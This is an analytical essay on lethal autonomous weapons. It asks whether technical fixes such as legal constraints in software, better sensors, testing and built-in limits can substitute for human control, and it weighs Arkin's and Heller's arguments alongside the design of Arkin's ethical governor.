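# Technical fixes for autonomous weapons: can better programming substitute for human control?

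## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would a technical fix for one be?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a person intervening. UN documents call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS, and campaigners call it a "killer robot". Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships in places with few or no civilians. Militaries are now becoming interested in using them against a wider range of targets and in more places, which increases the risk of striking the wrong thing. One response to that risk is a technical fix, which is a change to a weapon's software, sensors, testing or built-in limits intended to make its autonomous use acceptable.

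Identifying a target means working out what a detected object is, selecting it means choosing it for attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how a weapon can do all three without a person. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. It compares the readings with a target profile, the set of features that makes the weapon treat something as a target, and a match triggers the strike. None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine that explodes under a certain weight fits the description, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

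The more elaborate examples include close-in weapon systems, the fast-firing guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles, and active protection systems, which do a similar job for armoured vehicles. Crews usually supervise both and can call off the firing. Some loitering munitions, flying weapons that circle over an area until they find something to hit, are also examples.

### One attack, from launch to impact

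The Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI, attacks radars. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, uses it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) as an example that shows where human involvement in such an attack ends.

Most of the human work in using the Harpy comes before launch. People decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, assemble a library of the signals that enemy air-defence radars emit, and set how close a match the weapon needs before it may strike. A crew then launches the weapon into a chosen area, which they can do even without intelligence on where any radar is. The Harpy orbits, searches for radar emissions and compares each one with the library. It dives when it confirms a match, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

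At launch, the crew knows the area and the kind of object that can trigger a strike, but not which radar the weapon will hit, if any, when and exactly where it will hit, or who will be standing nearby. The ICRC attributes most of the legal difficulty to this gap in the user's knowledge, because the user of an ordinary weapon chooses a particular target at a particular time and place.

Sari divides checking a target into four tasks: gathering information about it, judging how reliable that information is, classifying it under the law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. With the Harpy, people complete only the legal classification before launch, and they do it for a category of objects. The machine does the other three tasks. Sari points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the object in front of the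 sensor is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

Soldiers call the whole sequence "detect to engage", or the kill chain. According to the American think tank CNAS (2021), its steps include tracking targets, ranking them by priority, timing the shot and homing in, and the US military eventually built weapons that combined automation of all the steps. So a weapon can become autonomous gradually, through upgrades none of which looks decisive.

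### What falls outside the definition

Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it both selects targets and applies force to them on its own. A remotely piloted drone may fly thousands of kilometres from its crew while a person still makes every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Being able to steer itself or lock on to a target that a person has picked would not make it one either.

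Software that recommends targets also falls outside the definition. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used algorithmic tools to generate lists of people and pick military objectives in Gaza, and two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, have become the standard examples. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian report on the UN talks, cautions against confusing them with weapons that carry out attacks without human intervention. That distinction is correct by definition, but it is less reassuring than it may seem, because people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, a habit researchers call automation bias. A person who approves every name on a list has contributed little to the choice.

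A weapon is harder to classify when people choose a group and the weapon picks within it. The chair of the UN talks proposed a test for such cases in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under this test, if the attackers have determined the specific group, such as one formation they have located, they have chosen the targets. If they have named only a class of objects and the system determines which members to strike, the weapon is autonomous.

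A common shorthand places the person in, on or out of "the loop" of decisions.

- *In the loop:* the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches this roughly to the category that the US Department of Defense calls semi-autonomous.
- *On the loop:* the weapon selects and engages by itself while a person watches and can override it. A ship's defence gun under supervision works this way.
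- *Out of the loop:* the weapon selects and engages with nobody supervising in a position to step in. A Harpy that its crew could not recall would be an example.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes supervised systems, which operators can override. Supervision is useful only if the operator has time to intervene. An older Department of Defense text, since replaced, allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against saturation attacks, in which more missiles or shells arrive at once than a crew can deal with one by one. It barred those weapons from selecting humans as targets. During such a fast attack, however, the crew also has little chance to correct the weapon.

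### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, governs the conduct of armed conflict. Three of its rules come up often in arguments about autonomous weapons.

*Distinction* means that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are always military by nature, but others become lawful targets only while an army uses them. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks because enemy soldiers have taken some over. The weapon may well strike civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape, even though it is working exactly as its makers intended.

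*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose a Harpy finds a hostile radar. Striking it in an empty field raises little concern about proportionality, but striking it beside an occupied block of flats may be unlawful, even though the radar's signal is the same in both places. The military advantage also varies, since destroying the radar may matter a great deal on the night of an air raid against the whole defence network and much less a week later.

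*Precautions in attack* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify targets, reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a commander has two loitering munitions and the crew can call off only one of them in flight, the ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions requires the commander to use that one in some circumstances. The duty may even require a weapon that is not autonomous, if using one is feasible and would spare civilians by letting a person intervene.

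These duties bind people and states. The user of an autonomous weapon makes no further choice after activating it, so the ICRC concludes that, at activation, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. This demand is manageable only if something keeps the range of possible strikes small, which is one reason lawyers take an interest in engineering.

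### Where states discuss it

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols cover particular kinds of weapon, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but autonomous weapons have no protocol of their own. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on successive drafts by its chair, known as the "rolling text", and in September 2026 it agreed on a report with elements for a possible instrument. The CCW's Review Conference that November gave the group two more years, Anews reported, and left open whether the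 result will be binding.

### Four kinds of technical fix

Technical fixes come in four kinds: legal constraints in software, better perception, testing and certification, and built-in limits with shut-off devices. The makers of the truck-hunting weapon could program it to break off an attack whenever it detects people on foot near the truck. They could give it a better camera and better recognition software, so that it confuses army trucks with civilian ones less often. They could run it through thousands of trials before selling it. Or they could confine it to one stretch of road for one hour and have it destroy itself afterwards.

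**Legal constraints in software** turn rules of war into conditions that the program must satisfy before it fires. In the ambitious version, the machine makes the legal assessment itself, including proportionality. Sari, in his Lieber Institute article, notes wide agreement that current systems cannot do this. In the modest version, the weapon disengages whenever a strike would raise a legal question it cannot handle. This is far easier to build, but the weapon might seldom fire. It would have to hold fire even when the only expected harm was damage to a civilian building, because such damage already calls for a proportionality assessment.

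**Better perception** would improve what the weapon detects and how well it classifies it. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode in which it learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and then compares them with what its optical seeker picks up. Sari observes that the features it matches are stand-ins for the ones that matter in law. A sharper image improves the match between the object and the profile, but it does not establish that everything fitting the profile is a lawful target, as the case of the families fleeing in their trucks shows.

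**Testing and certification** are ways to find out what a weapon does, at first without changing it. They include trials, simulations and a state's legal review of a new weapon. Testers assess two properties that are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently a system does what its designers built it to do, and predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in given circumstances. A Harpy that never missed a matching radar would be very reliable, but its crew might still not know which radar it would hit.

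**Built-in limits and shut-off devices** restrict the weapon regardless of its software's assessment of a target. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) lists most of them: limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; timely deactivation; self-destruct mechanisms; and a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission.

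Much of this engineering guards against failure. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed causes of failure that included human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. Fixes for such faults are valuable and fairly uncontroversial. In the truck case, however, nothing has broken, so a fix has to supply some of the judgement that a person would otherwise have exercised.

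### Supporting control and replacing it

Human control is the ability of people to decide on, foresee, limit and stop a weapon's use of force. Scholars and campaigners use the term "meaningful human control" to exclude control that is merely nominal. The UN drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whose extent varies with the circumstances of use. Just Security complains, fairly, that people often use such phrases interchangeably, although some concern technical capacity and others military policy.

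The claim that technical fixes can support human control is easy to confuse with the bolder claim that they can replace it. Fixes support control by giving people a weapon whose actions they can foresee and stop. The bolder claim is that a good enough machine would not need a person to control it. The same device can be used to support control or to replace it. A one-hour timer gives more control to a commander who sets it after studying who uses the road and who keeps watching the road. But if an army cites the timer as its reason for skipping either step, it is using the timer as a substitute for the commander's control.

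If tests show that a weapon makes fewer errors, people can rely on it more safely, which supports the modest claim. The bold claim also requires that human control have no purpose beyond reducing errors, and tests cannot establish that.

The modest claim has broad support. The GGE on LAWS draft says that states should ensure human judgement and control through time limits, boundaries and deactivation. The ICRC wants many of the same features, but it denies that including a self-deactivation mechanism or any similar device is enough to fulfil the duty of precautions, and it holds that people cannot delegate the judgement that an attack is lawful. *Operationalising human control*, an article from Grounded Curiosity, states just as firmly that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use. If so, good programming cannot substitute for it either, because programming is human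 input in an earlier phase.

Sari disagrees with the ICRC about delegation. If people must make every legal determination before activation, and nobody can confirm the particular target until afterwards, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. The ICRC could answer that where an area contains only enemy warships, a commander can judge all the possible strikes at once without knowing which will happen. Sari would reply that the duty to verify applies to each particular object. They therefore disagree about whether approving a set of strikes in advance amounts to verifying each one, and the ICRC's case looks stronger when the set is smaller and more uniform. Even so, Sari would let a machine take over a verification task only where the operator can anticipate how it will perform and account afterwards for how it did. A weapon could have an excellent record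 of accuracy without meeting that condition.

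## Would software break the laws of war less often than people do?

The strongest case for relying on better programming is that soldiers commit crimes and make fatal mistakes, and software might do both less often. If it did, insisting on human control would lead to more civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued this since at least 2009. His critics have replied at length, and *Robots and Respect*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, presents most of the debate as two rounds between Arkin and his opponents.

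### Arkin's argument

Arkin spreads the argument over several papers, chiefly *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) and *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, an essay that cites a UN report of April 2013. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and neither legislation nor training has stopped them.
2. Much of the cause lies in human biology and psychology, which machines need not share.
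3. Machines can have senses and speed that soldiers lack.
4. A machine does not have to be perfect. It has to obey the law better than soldiers do.
5. No fundamental scientific barrier prevents engineers from building one.

If all five hold, such weapons would save civilian lives, and Arkin thinks there might be a moral duty to use them. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's position, as he reads it, that there is a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities.

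Fear is the clearest example of a human emotion that a machine doesn't need. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car that won't slow down has a second or two to decide whether it carries a bomb, and if he waits to find out, he may die. A robot could wait, and if the car did carry a bomb, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier. Arkin calls this acting conservatively. He also expects machines to be free of anger and frustration, and to avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe. As an example, he cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

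Arkin expects robots to have sensors that outperform human eyes and ears, including radar that works through walls, and computers that combine data from many sources faster than a person could read it. The last advantage he lists is that a robot working among soldiers could record what they do and report crimes, and its presence alone might deter some.

He heavily qualifies the fifth premise. He writes that machines could obey the law better than soldiers, but "not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow situations that raise few moral questions. He has in mind wars between states, with robots working alongside soldiers, and says the technology is no short-term answer for counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he wrote that battlefield use of ethical software was "likely a decade or two away".

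Because of these doubts, Arkin backed a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards, though he called an outright ban premature. The two positions are consistent because his argument supports fielding a machine only once someone has shown that it outperforms soldiers.

### What troops in Iraq told the Army

Arkin's main modern evidence about soldiers is MHAT IV, a US Army survey named after the Mental Health Advisory Team that ran it. The team questioned about 1,300 soldiers and 450 Marines in Iraq in August and September 2006. It was the fourth such survey and the first to ask about battlefield ethics. Arkin takes most of the figures below directly from the survey report. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* and the Sun Journal reported the figures on torture.

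| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to get important information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| Did *not* agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
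| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen percent of all respondents agreed that troops should treat every non-combatant as an insurgent, and about 10% said they had themselves mistreated non-combatants. Those with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

At the Pentagon's press briefing, Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, urged reporters to keep the numbers in perspective. Pollock said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and credited good leadership (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Findings of Mental Health Assessment*). That may be true of torture, but it can't be true of mistreatment in general, which one respondent in ten admitted to.

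*Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek 2007) reports that the team chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the percentages don't describe the whole force. The link with anger is also weaker evidence than it seems, because troops in heavy fighting have more to be angry about and more opportunities to hurt someone.

The larger problem is the survey's definition of mistreatment, which Wood explains covered stealing from non-combatants, needlessly destroying or damaging their property, and hitting or kicking them. Troops commit these offences on foot patrols and house searches. Loitering munitions would not take over that work, and a gun that chose its own targets would not have prevented the hitting or kicking. Arkin's comparison requires the rate at which troops attacked people they had no right to attack, and the published figures don't include it. The troops were also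 fighting a counterinsurgency, the setting in which he expects his machines to be of least use for years, so the evidence of human failure comes from a different kind of war than the one in which he expects machines to do better.

Arkin cites older evidence that is more relevant because it concerns killing. In a 1975 study of American veterans of Vietnam, all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. These figures don't separate witnesses from participants.

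He also lists motives that lead people to kill civilians in war, including revenge, punishment, profit, the wish to dominate, and the belief that the killing is militarily useful. He correctly observes that these motives are alien to artificial intelligence, but several of them are policies. A government that wants to punish a town doesn't need angry soldiers, and it could write the town into a target profile. Software would then carry out the order in full, whereas some soldiers might refuse or deliberately miss. Arkin briefly acknowledges this difficulty when he lists, among the objections to his view, that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse an order.

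### Heller on the psychology of error

Soldiers commit crimes, but they also make honest mistakes, perhaps at least as often. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, builds his case on these mistakes. His paper *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and acts on his conclusions.

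Heller considers an example from Human Rights Watch in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Human Rights Watch says a human soldier would recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect one person charging and two people armed. Heller grants that a person is better able to understand the scene, even if the toys look real and the mother says nothing to reveal that it is a game. He then supposes that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has just lost a friend, and is in the middle of a loud and terrifying battle. This recruit is still able to understand the scene, but will quite likely fail to do so.

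Heller backs this with dozens of experiments. Some of the more telling:

- *Sleep.* In a study of Norwegian military cadets, 59% of those who were extremely short of sleep were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody could positively identify as combatants.
- *Anxiety.* Researchers made police officers anxious and had them decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Wrong responses almost doubled, to nearly 20%.
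- *Stereotypes.* American cadets who first saw pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing more often mistook tools for guns.
- *Holding a gun.* Students who held a gun while looking at pictures were likelier to think that the man in the picture had one too. Those who held a ball did better.
- *Order of information.* Operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, judged the same aircraft differently depending on whether the misleading clue came early or late in its track.

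Training does not seem to help much. When researchers put naval air-defence officers through six realistic 18-minute scenarios, the experienced officers showed the same biases as the novices. US Army and Canadian reviews of ways to correct such biases reached pessimistic conclusions, largely because the methods require people to slow down and reflect, which they can rarely do in combat.

Heller's account of soldiers' biases is persuasive, even allowing for the differences between a laboratory and a firefight. It also suggests a better argument for software than its lack of anger. Heller insists that an autonomous weapon never decides anything, because it executes rules that people wrote beforehand. If so, the comparison is between people who judge a target on the spot, tired and frightened, and people who wrote the rules months earlier in an office, with time to think and colleagues to check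 their work. The rule-writers avoid nearly all the stress-related biases on Heller's list, but they know nothing about the particular car, street and family that the weapon will encounter.

That gap undermines some of Heller's own examples. In 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The military expected a car bomb in a car of a certain make and model at a certain place, found a match, and discounted the signs that it was the wrong car. In 2015 American forces destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan partly because its arches matched those of a nearby Taliban base, though arches are common in the region. Target profiles use the same sort of features, such as a car's make, model and location or a building's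 style of arch. A weapon with that car's profile would have struck the same car even without confirmation bias.

Heller offers much less evidence that machines would do better. He thinks it is "only a matter of time" before they obey the law better than soldiers, and points to rapid progress in sensors and AI. One of his examples is a commercial scanner that recognises certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Suppose this means it is right 95 times in 100 about armed and unarmed people alike. In a crowd of 1,000 with ten armed people, it would flag nine or ten of them, along with about fifty who carried nothing. Heller's list of human errors includes ignoring how rare the thing being looked for is, but software makes the same error unless someone builds in a correction. His article shows that soldiers set a low standard, but not that any machine has exceeded it.

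Some researchers doubt that software would break the laws of war less often than people do. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons won't cause more civilian casualties than conventional war, but calls this assumption optimistic because many of the weapons will probably not meet that standard.

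### Which human is the benchmark?

Arkin and Heller mostly compare the machine with a soldier who has a rifle and his own eyes. But any army able to build the machine could also give a human operator the same technology. An operator who controls an armed ground robot by radio from a few kilometres away is in no danger, so she too can hold fire when she is unsure, risking only the robot. She can also use its radar to see through walls and read the combined data on a screen. Watching soldiers for crimes requires a camera but no weapon, autonomous or otherwise.

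Most of Arkin's list therefore supports better equipment and unmanned vehicles, whether a person or software decides to fire. Autonomy itself adds only speed, the ability to keep operating when the enemy jams the radio link, and freedom from human moods and biases. Those are real advantages, and remote operators have failings too. Arkin cites reports that investigators faulted drone crews for Afghan civilian deaths, and he worries that killing from a distance numbs people to it.

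Software alone would find it harder to outperform a person and a program together than a person alone, if either could stop an attack and both had to approve it. Arkin's prototype "ethical governor", software that blocks attacks its rules forbid, could be installed in a weapon that a person fires. Suppose that, out of every hundred unlawful attacks proposed, the person alone would let ten through and the program alone would let five through. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together would let through only one in 200. That is a tenth of the program's rate alone, even though the person is the worse judge. This arrangement would also block more lawful attacks, which commanders would see as a drawback.

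The arithmetic holds only if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, and automation bias can link them. If the person simply agrees with the program, the pair does no better than the program alone. If the person approves most decisions because a computer has checked them, the pair may do worse than a careful person would.

### Can anyone measure the rates?

The claim that software breaks the law less often than soldiers do requires comparing the share of attacks that are unlawful for each, under similar conditions. Arkin himself asks for "comparable circumstances". These shares are hard to measure, for reasons that collecting more data would not fix.

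Whether an attack was lawful depends partly on what the attacker knew and expected. If two strikes each kill four civilians, one may be a crime and the other lawful because the commander had good grounds to think the building was empty. A strike that hurts nobody can also be unlawful if its target was a civilian. A count of the dead is therefore useful in itself, but it doesn't measure how many violations occurred. Violations also stay hidden. Judging by answers to the MHAT IV survey, around half of troops might not report a comrade who killed an innocent person.

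The number of attacks to divide by is just as hard to establish. A fair comparison has to include the occasions when a soldier could have fired and rightly did not, which armies record far less reliably than shots fired. Arkin repeats a famous claim from the Second World War that only 15% of a group of American soldiers had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have disputed the figure. But if it is even partly right, some of what looks like weak soldiering is a reluctance to kill, which must have spared some people whom a rule-following machine would have shot.

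Armies use autonomous weapons first where the job is easiest and few civilians are nearby. The weapons' raw record will therefore look better than that of infantry in a city, even if the software is worse at telling civilians from combatants.

Testers could measure something narrower by showing soldiers and software the same scenes, under the same time limit, and counting how often each mistakes a civilian for a fighter. The experiments that Heller collects amount to the human half of such a trial. The trial would measure recognition, not whether an attack was proportionate, but it would be better evidence than the present mixture of surveys and forecasts.

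Even a reliable violation rate would settle less than Arkin hopes, because the number of unlawful attacks also depends on how many attacks there are. If autonomous weapons halved the rate but tripled the number of attacks, because they are cheap and risk-free for their owners, civilians would suffer 50% more violations. Heller considers the worry that such weapons make it easier for democracies to go to war the most persuasive objection to them. He adds that weapons which spare civilians would strengthen the objection, because fear of civilian deaths also restrains governments. He replies that most modern weapons have had the same effect. That is a fair answer to someone who objects only to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that fewer errors per attack would mean fewer victims.

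### One fault in a thousand weapons

An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. Soldiers usually make different mistakes at different times, but a thousand copies of one program have the same flaw, and the same conditions will set it off in all of them.

If soldiers fight 1,000 engagements a day and wrongly attack in 2% of them, more or less independently, they will make about 20 wrongful attacks a day and hardly ever more than 35. Software with an average error rate of 1% might make about ten every day. Or it might make none for months and then, on one day in a hundred, attack wrongly in all 1,000 engagements because an enemy spoofed a signal or an update went wrong. Both patterns average ten a day, so a study that reported only the mean would not distinguish them.

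Comparing long-run civilian deaths from rare software faults and common human mistakes requires knowing the average for each, and a fault that appears once in a hundred days may not have appeared yet. This weakens the argument that the kind of error doesn't matter as long as fewer civilians die overall. Software faults can also be harder to stop after the first wrong attack. A unit that kills a family by mistake can stop and think before the next house, while weapons already sent on a thousand separate missions keep going unless somebody notices in time and can still reach them. A sudden burst of attacks on the wrong country's ships might also start a war, which scattered mistakes by individual sailors are less likely to do.

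People's errors are less independent than in the example. Heller describes groupthink, the pull towards agreement in tight groups under pressure, and a false intelligence report can mislead a whole army. Just under 10% of the troops in MHAT IV said that their units modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, an error shared by everyone in the unit. Once engineers find a software fault, however, they can correct it in every weapon at once, whereas no one has found an equivalent fix for stereotyping in people. A lower average rate of violations therefore still favours software, but it answers the worry about shared faults only if something limits how many weapons can act on the same fault before a person finds out.

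### When the supervisor fails

Critics of human control have their best evidence on supervisors, who are expected to catch the software's mistakes but tend to trust its output too much. This automation bias, in the studies that Heller cites, affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals. Warning operators that the machine may be wrong doesn't prevent it. The problem grows as the machine improves, because an operator who has seen it be right 500 times has little reason to check the next answer.

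People can also trust a machine too little. The Vincennes' crew ignored its combat system, which correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, and believed that it was descending towards them. Arkin rightly cites the case as proof of what stress does to people, but it also shows that people can overrule a machine that has given them the right information. Attention is a further problem, because nobody can watch a screen with full concentration for hours, and people who have been half watching make errors when they must suddenly concentrate. Swarms of weapons would multiply the amount they have to watch.

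During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. The system had mistaken each aircraft for an enemy missile, and the people supervising it failed to prevent the attacks. A Pentagon advisory panel later noted that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

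Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how far trust in an AI system's advice depends on the person. In a survey experiment published in 2024, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, with descriptions that made the adviser sound more or less competent, and the researchers tracked who changed their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser mattered too. The respondents were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, so the effect may differ in size among trained crews. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that automation bias cannot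 be remedied, since the bias varied with things an army can influence, such as what operators know about the system and what their superiors tell them about its quality.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked in Gaza. According to the report, they mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli army rejected this account and said its analysts examine each target independently.

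All this is a strong argument against nominal control. A rule that only requires somebody to press a button can be satisfied by somebody who has no time, no independent information and no real freedom to refuse. Heller goes further and concludes that meaningful human control is a mistaken goal. He would replace it with "meaningful human certification", in which people vouch for the weapon instead of controlling it in use. Certifiers would have the advantage of not working under fire. But they too would be judging a machine with an impressive record, and nothing in Heller's own evidence on overtrust suggests they would be immune to it.

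The cases don't support removing people from the decision, either. In the Patriot shootdowns, the machine made the first mistake and the crews failed to catch it. Without the crews, the missiles would have hit the same two aircraft. By the magazine's account, the Gaza reviewers added very little, but removing them would have lost that small contribution without correcting the errors in the list. The Vincennes is the only case where people overruled a machine that was right, and it was right about the airliner's altitude, which doesn't show it would have been right about whether to shoot.

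Finally, Heller argues that battles between machines will become too fast for people to follow, so human control will fail however well it is designed. He is probably right about salvos of incoming missiles, and navies accepted this long ago. But the speed of battle cannot explain a 20-second check on a man whose name is on a list. According to the same report, the army often struck such men at home at night, and whoever set the pace could have allowed an hour for the check.

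## Can the laws of war be written into a weapon's software?

Programmers can write some of the laws of war into software fairly easily. They can code the ban on attacking hospitals as a map of hospitals and an instruction not to hit anything on it, which a computer will follow every time. The ban on excessive civilian harm is harder, because somebody first has to decide how much harm is excessive. Arkin's "ethical governor" is probably the most fully worked-out attempt to put both rules into one program. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents the design and a prototype that ran in simulation. The US Army Research Office paid for the work.

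The governor is named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The robot's governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it can block any proposal to use lethal force. For the demonstrations, the team deliberately made the proposing software try to attack every enemy it identified, so all the restraint had to come from the governor.

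### From proposed attack to permission

The governor handles each proposed attack in six steps.

1. *Proposal.* The robot's control software picks a target and sends a command to fire.
2. *Evidence.* The governor turns sensor readings, maps, mission orders and outside intelligence into short statements, such as "target is within kill zone" (an area where commanders have authorised attacks) or "target is near a cultural landmark". It treats a target as identified only if the certainty of the identification passes a threshold that people set before the mission.
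3. *Prohibitions.* The governor compares the statements with a list of forbidden situations, and a single match stops the attack. Some prohibitions come from the laws of war and stay in memory from one mission to the next. Others come from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fire.
4. *Obligations.* At least one mission order must require the attack, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged." Being allowed to fire is not enough.
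5. *Weapons and release points.* Starting with the most effective weapon, the governor tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards those that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage to buildings from the rest, and keeps the least harmful. If even that one does too much harm for a target of that importance, it moves on to a less effective weapon.
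6. *Permission or refusal.* If the search succeeds, the robot fires the chosen weapon from the chosen point. If not, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the operator.

In logical form, the rule is roughly this:

Permit ⇔ R ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₖ) ∧ ∃(w, r) [¬F(w, r) ∧ H(w, r) ≤ T(n)]

- R means that people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and that there is a military need for it.
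- D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
- F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions, and O₁ to Oₖ are the obligations.
- w is a weapon and r a release point from which it would destroy the target. F(w, r) is true if using that pair would break a prohibition.
- H is the estimated harm, and T(n) is the most harm the program tolerates for a target whose military necessity is n.

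The design errs towards restraint when the robot lacks evidence about the target, but towards firing when it lacks evidence about what the law protects nearby. If the robot can't identify the target, D is false and the robot holds fire. But if a hospital is missing from the map, the governor produces no statement that the target is near one, so the prohibition that should have stopped the attack doesn't apply.

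In the prototype, T(n) is a small table with five levels of military necessity. It allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Since "high" has no upper limit, a level 5 attack passes the proportionality test however much it would harm civilians, and only the prohibitions can still rule it out. Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical. An army would presumably use others, which someone would have to choose.

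Even the prohibitions changed when the team translated them into code. The laws of war protect cultural property from attack, but the governor blocks any attack on a target "in proximity" to a cultural landmark, which would include a tank parked beside a museum. The law does not specify a distance, so a programmer has to choose one. A building can also lose its legal protection in some circumstances, such as when soldiers fire from it, but the published condition has no exception for this. The law forbids making a hospital the object of an attack, while incidental damage to it falls under the proportionality rule. The governor instead rejects any release point from which the blast would damage the hospital at all.

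These changes make the weapon more cautious than the law requires, but they also show that encoding a rule involves interpreting it. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said that the logic needn't be deep because the content is "so explicit in many cases". That is fair for a hospital on a map, but even there his team had to decide what counted as a violation.

### What the simulations tested

The published demonstration has two scenarios. Both involve a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs.

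In one scenario, enemy fighters have gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside a kill zone. The team based it loosely on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The control software orders an attack, but the governor classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the attack and reports why.

In the other, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the mission orders require it, so the governor searches for a way to do it. It rejects bomb releases that would damage the hospital or the apartment building and permits one that spares both, even though the people in the taxi may die. The table allows this because the mission's necessity is level 2, which tolerates low collateral damage. At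 level 1, the governor would have to reject that release and try the missiles.

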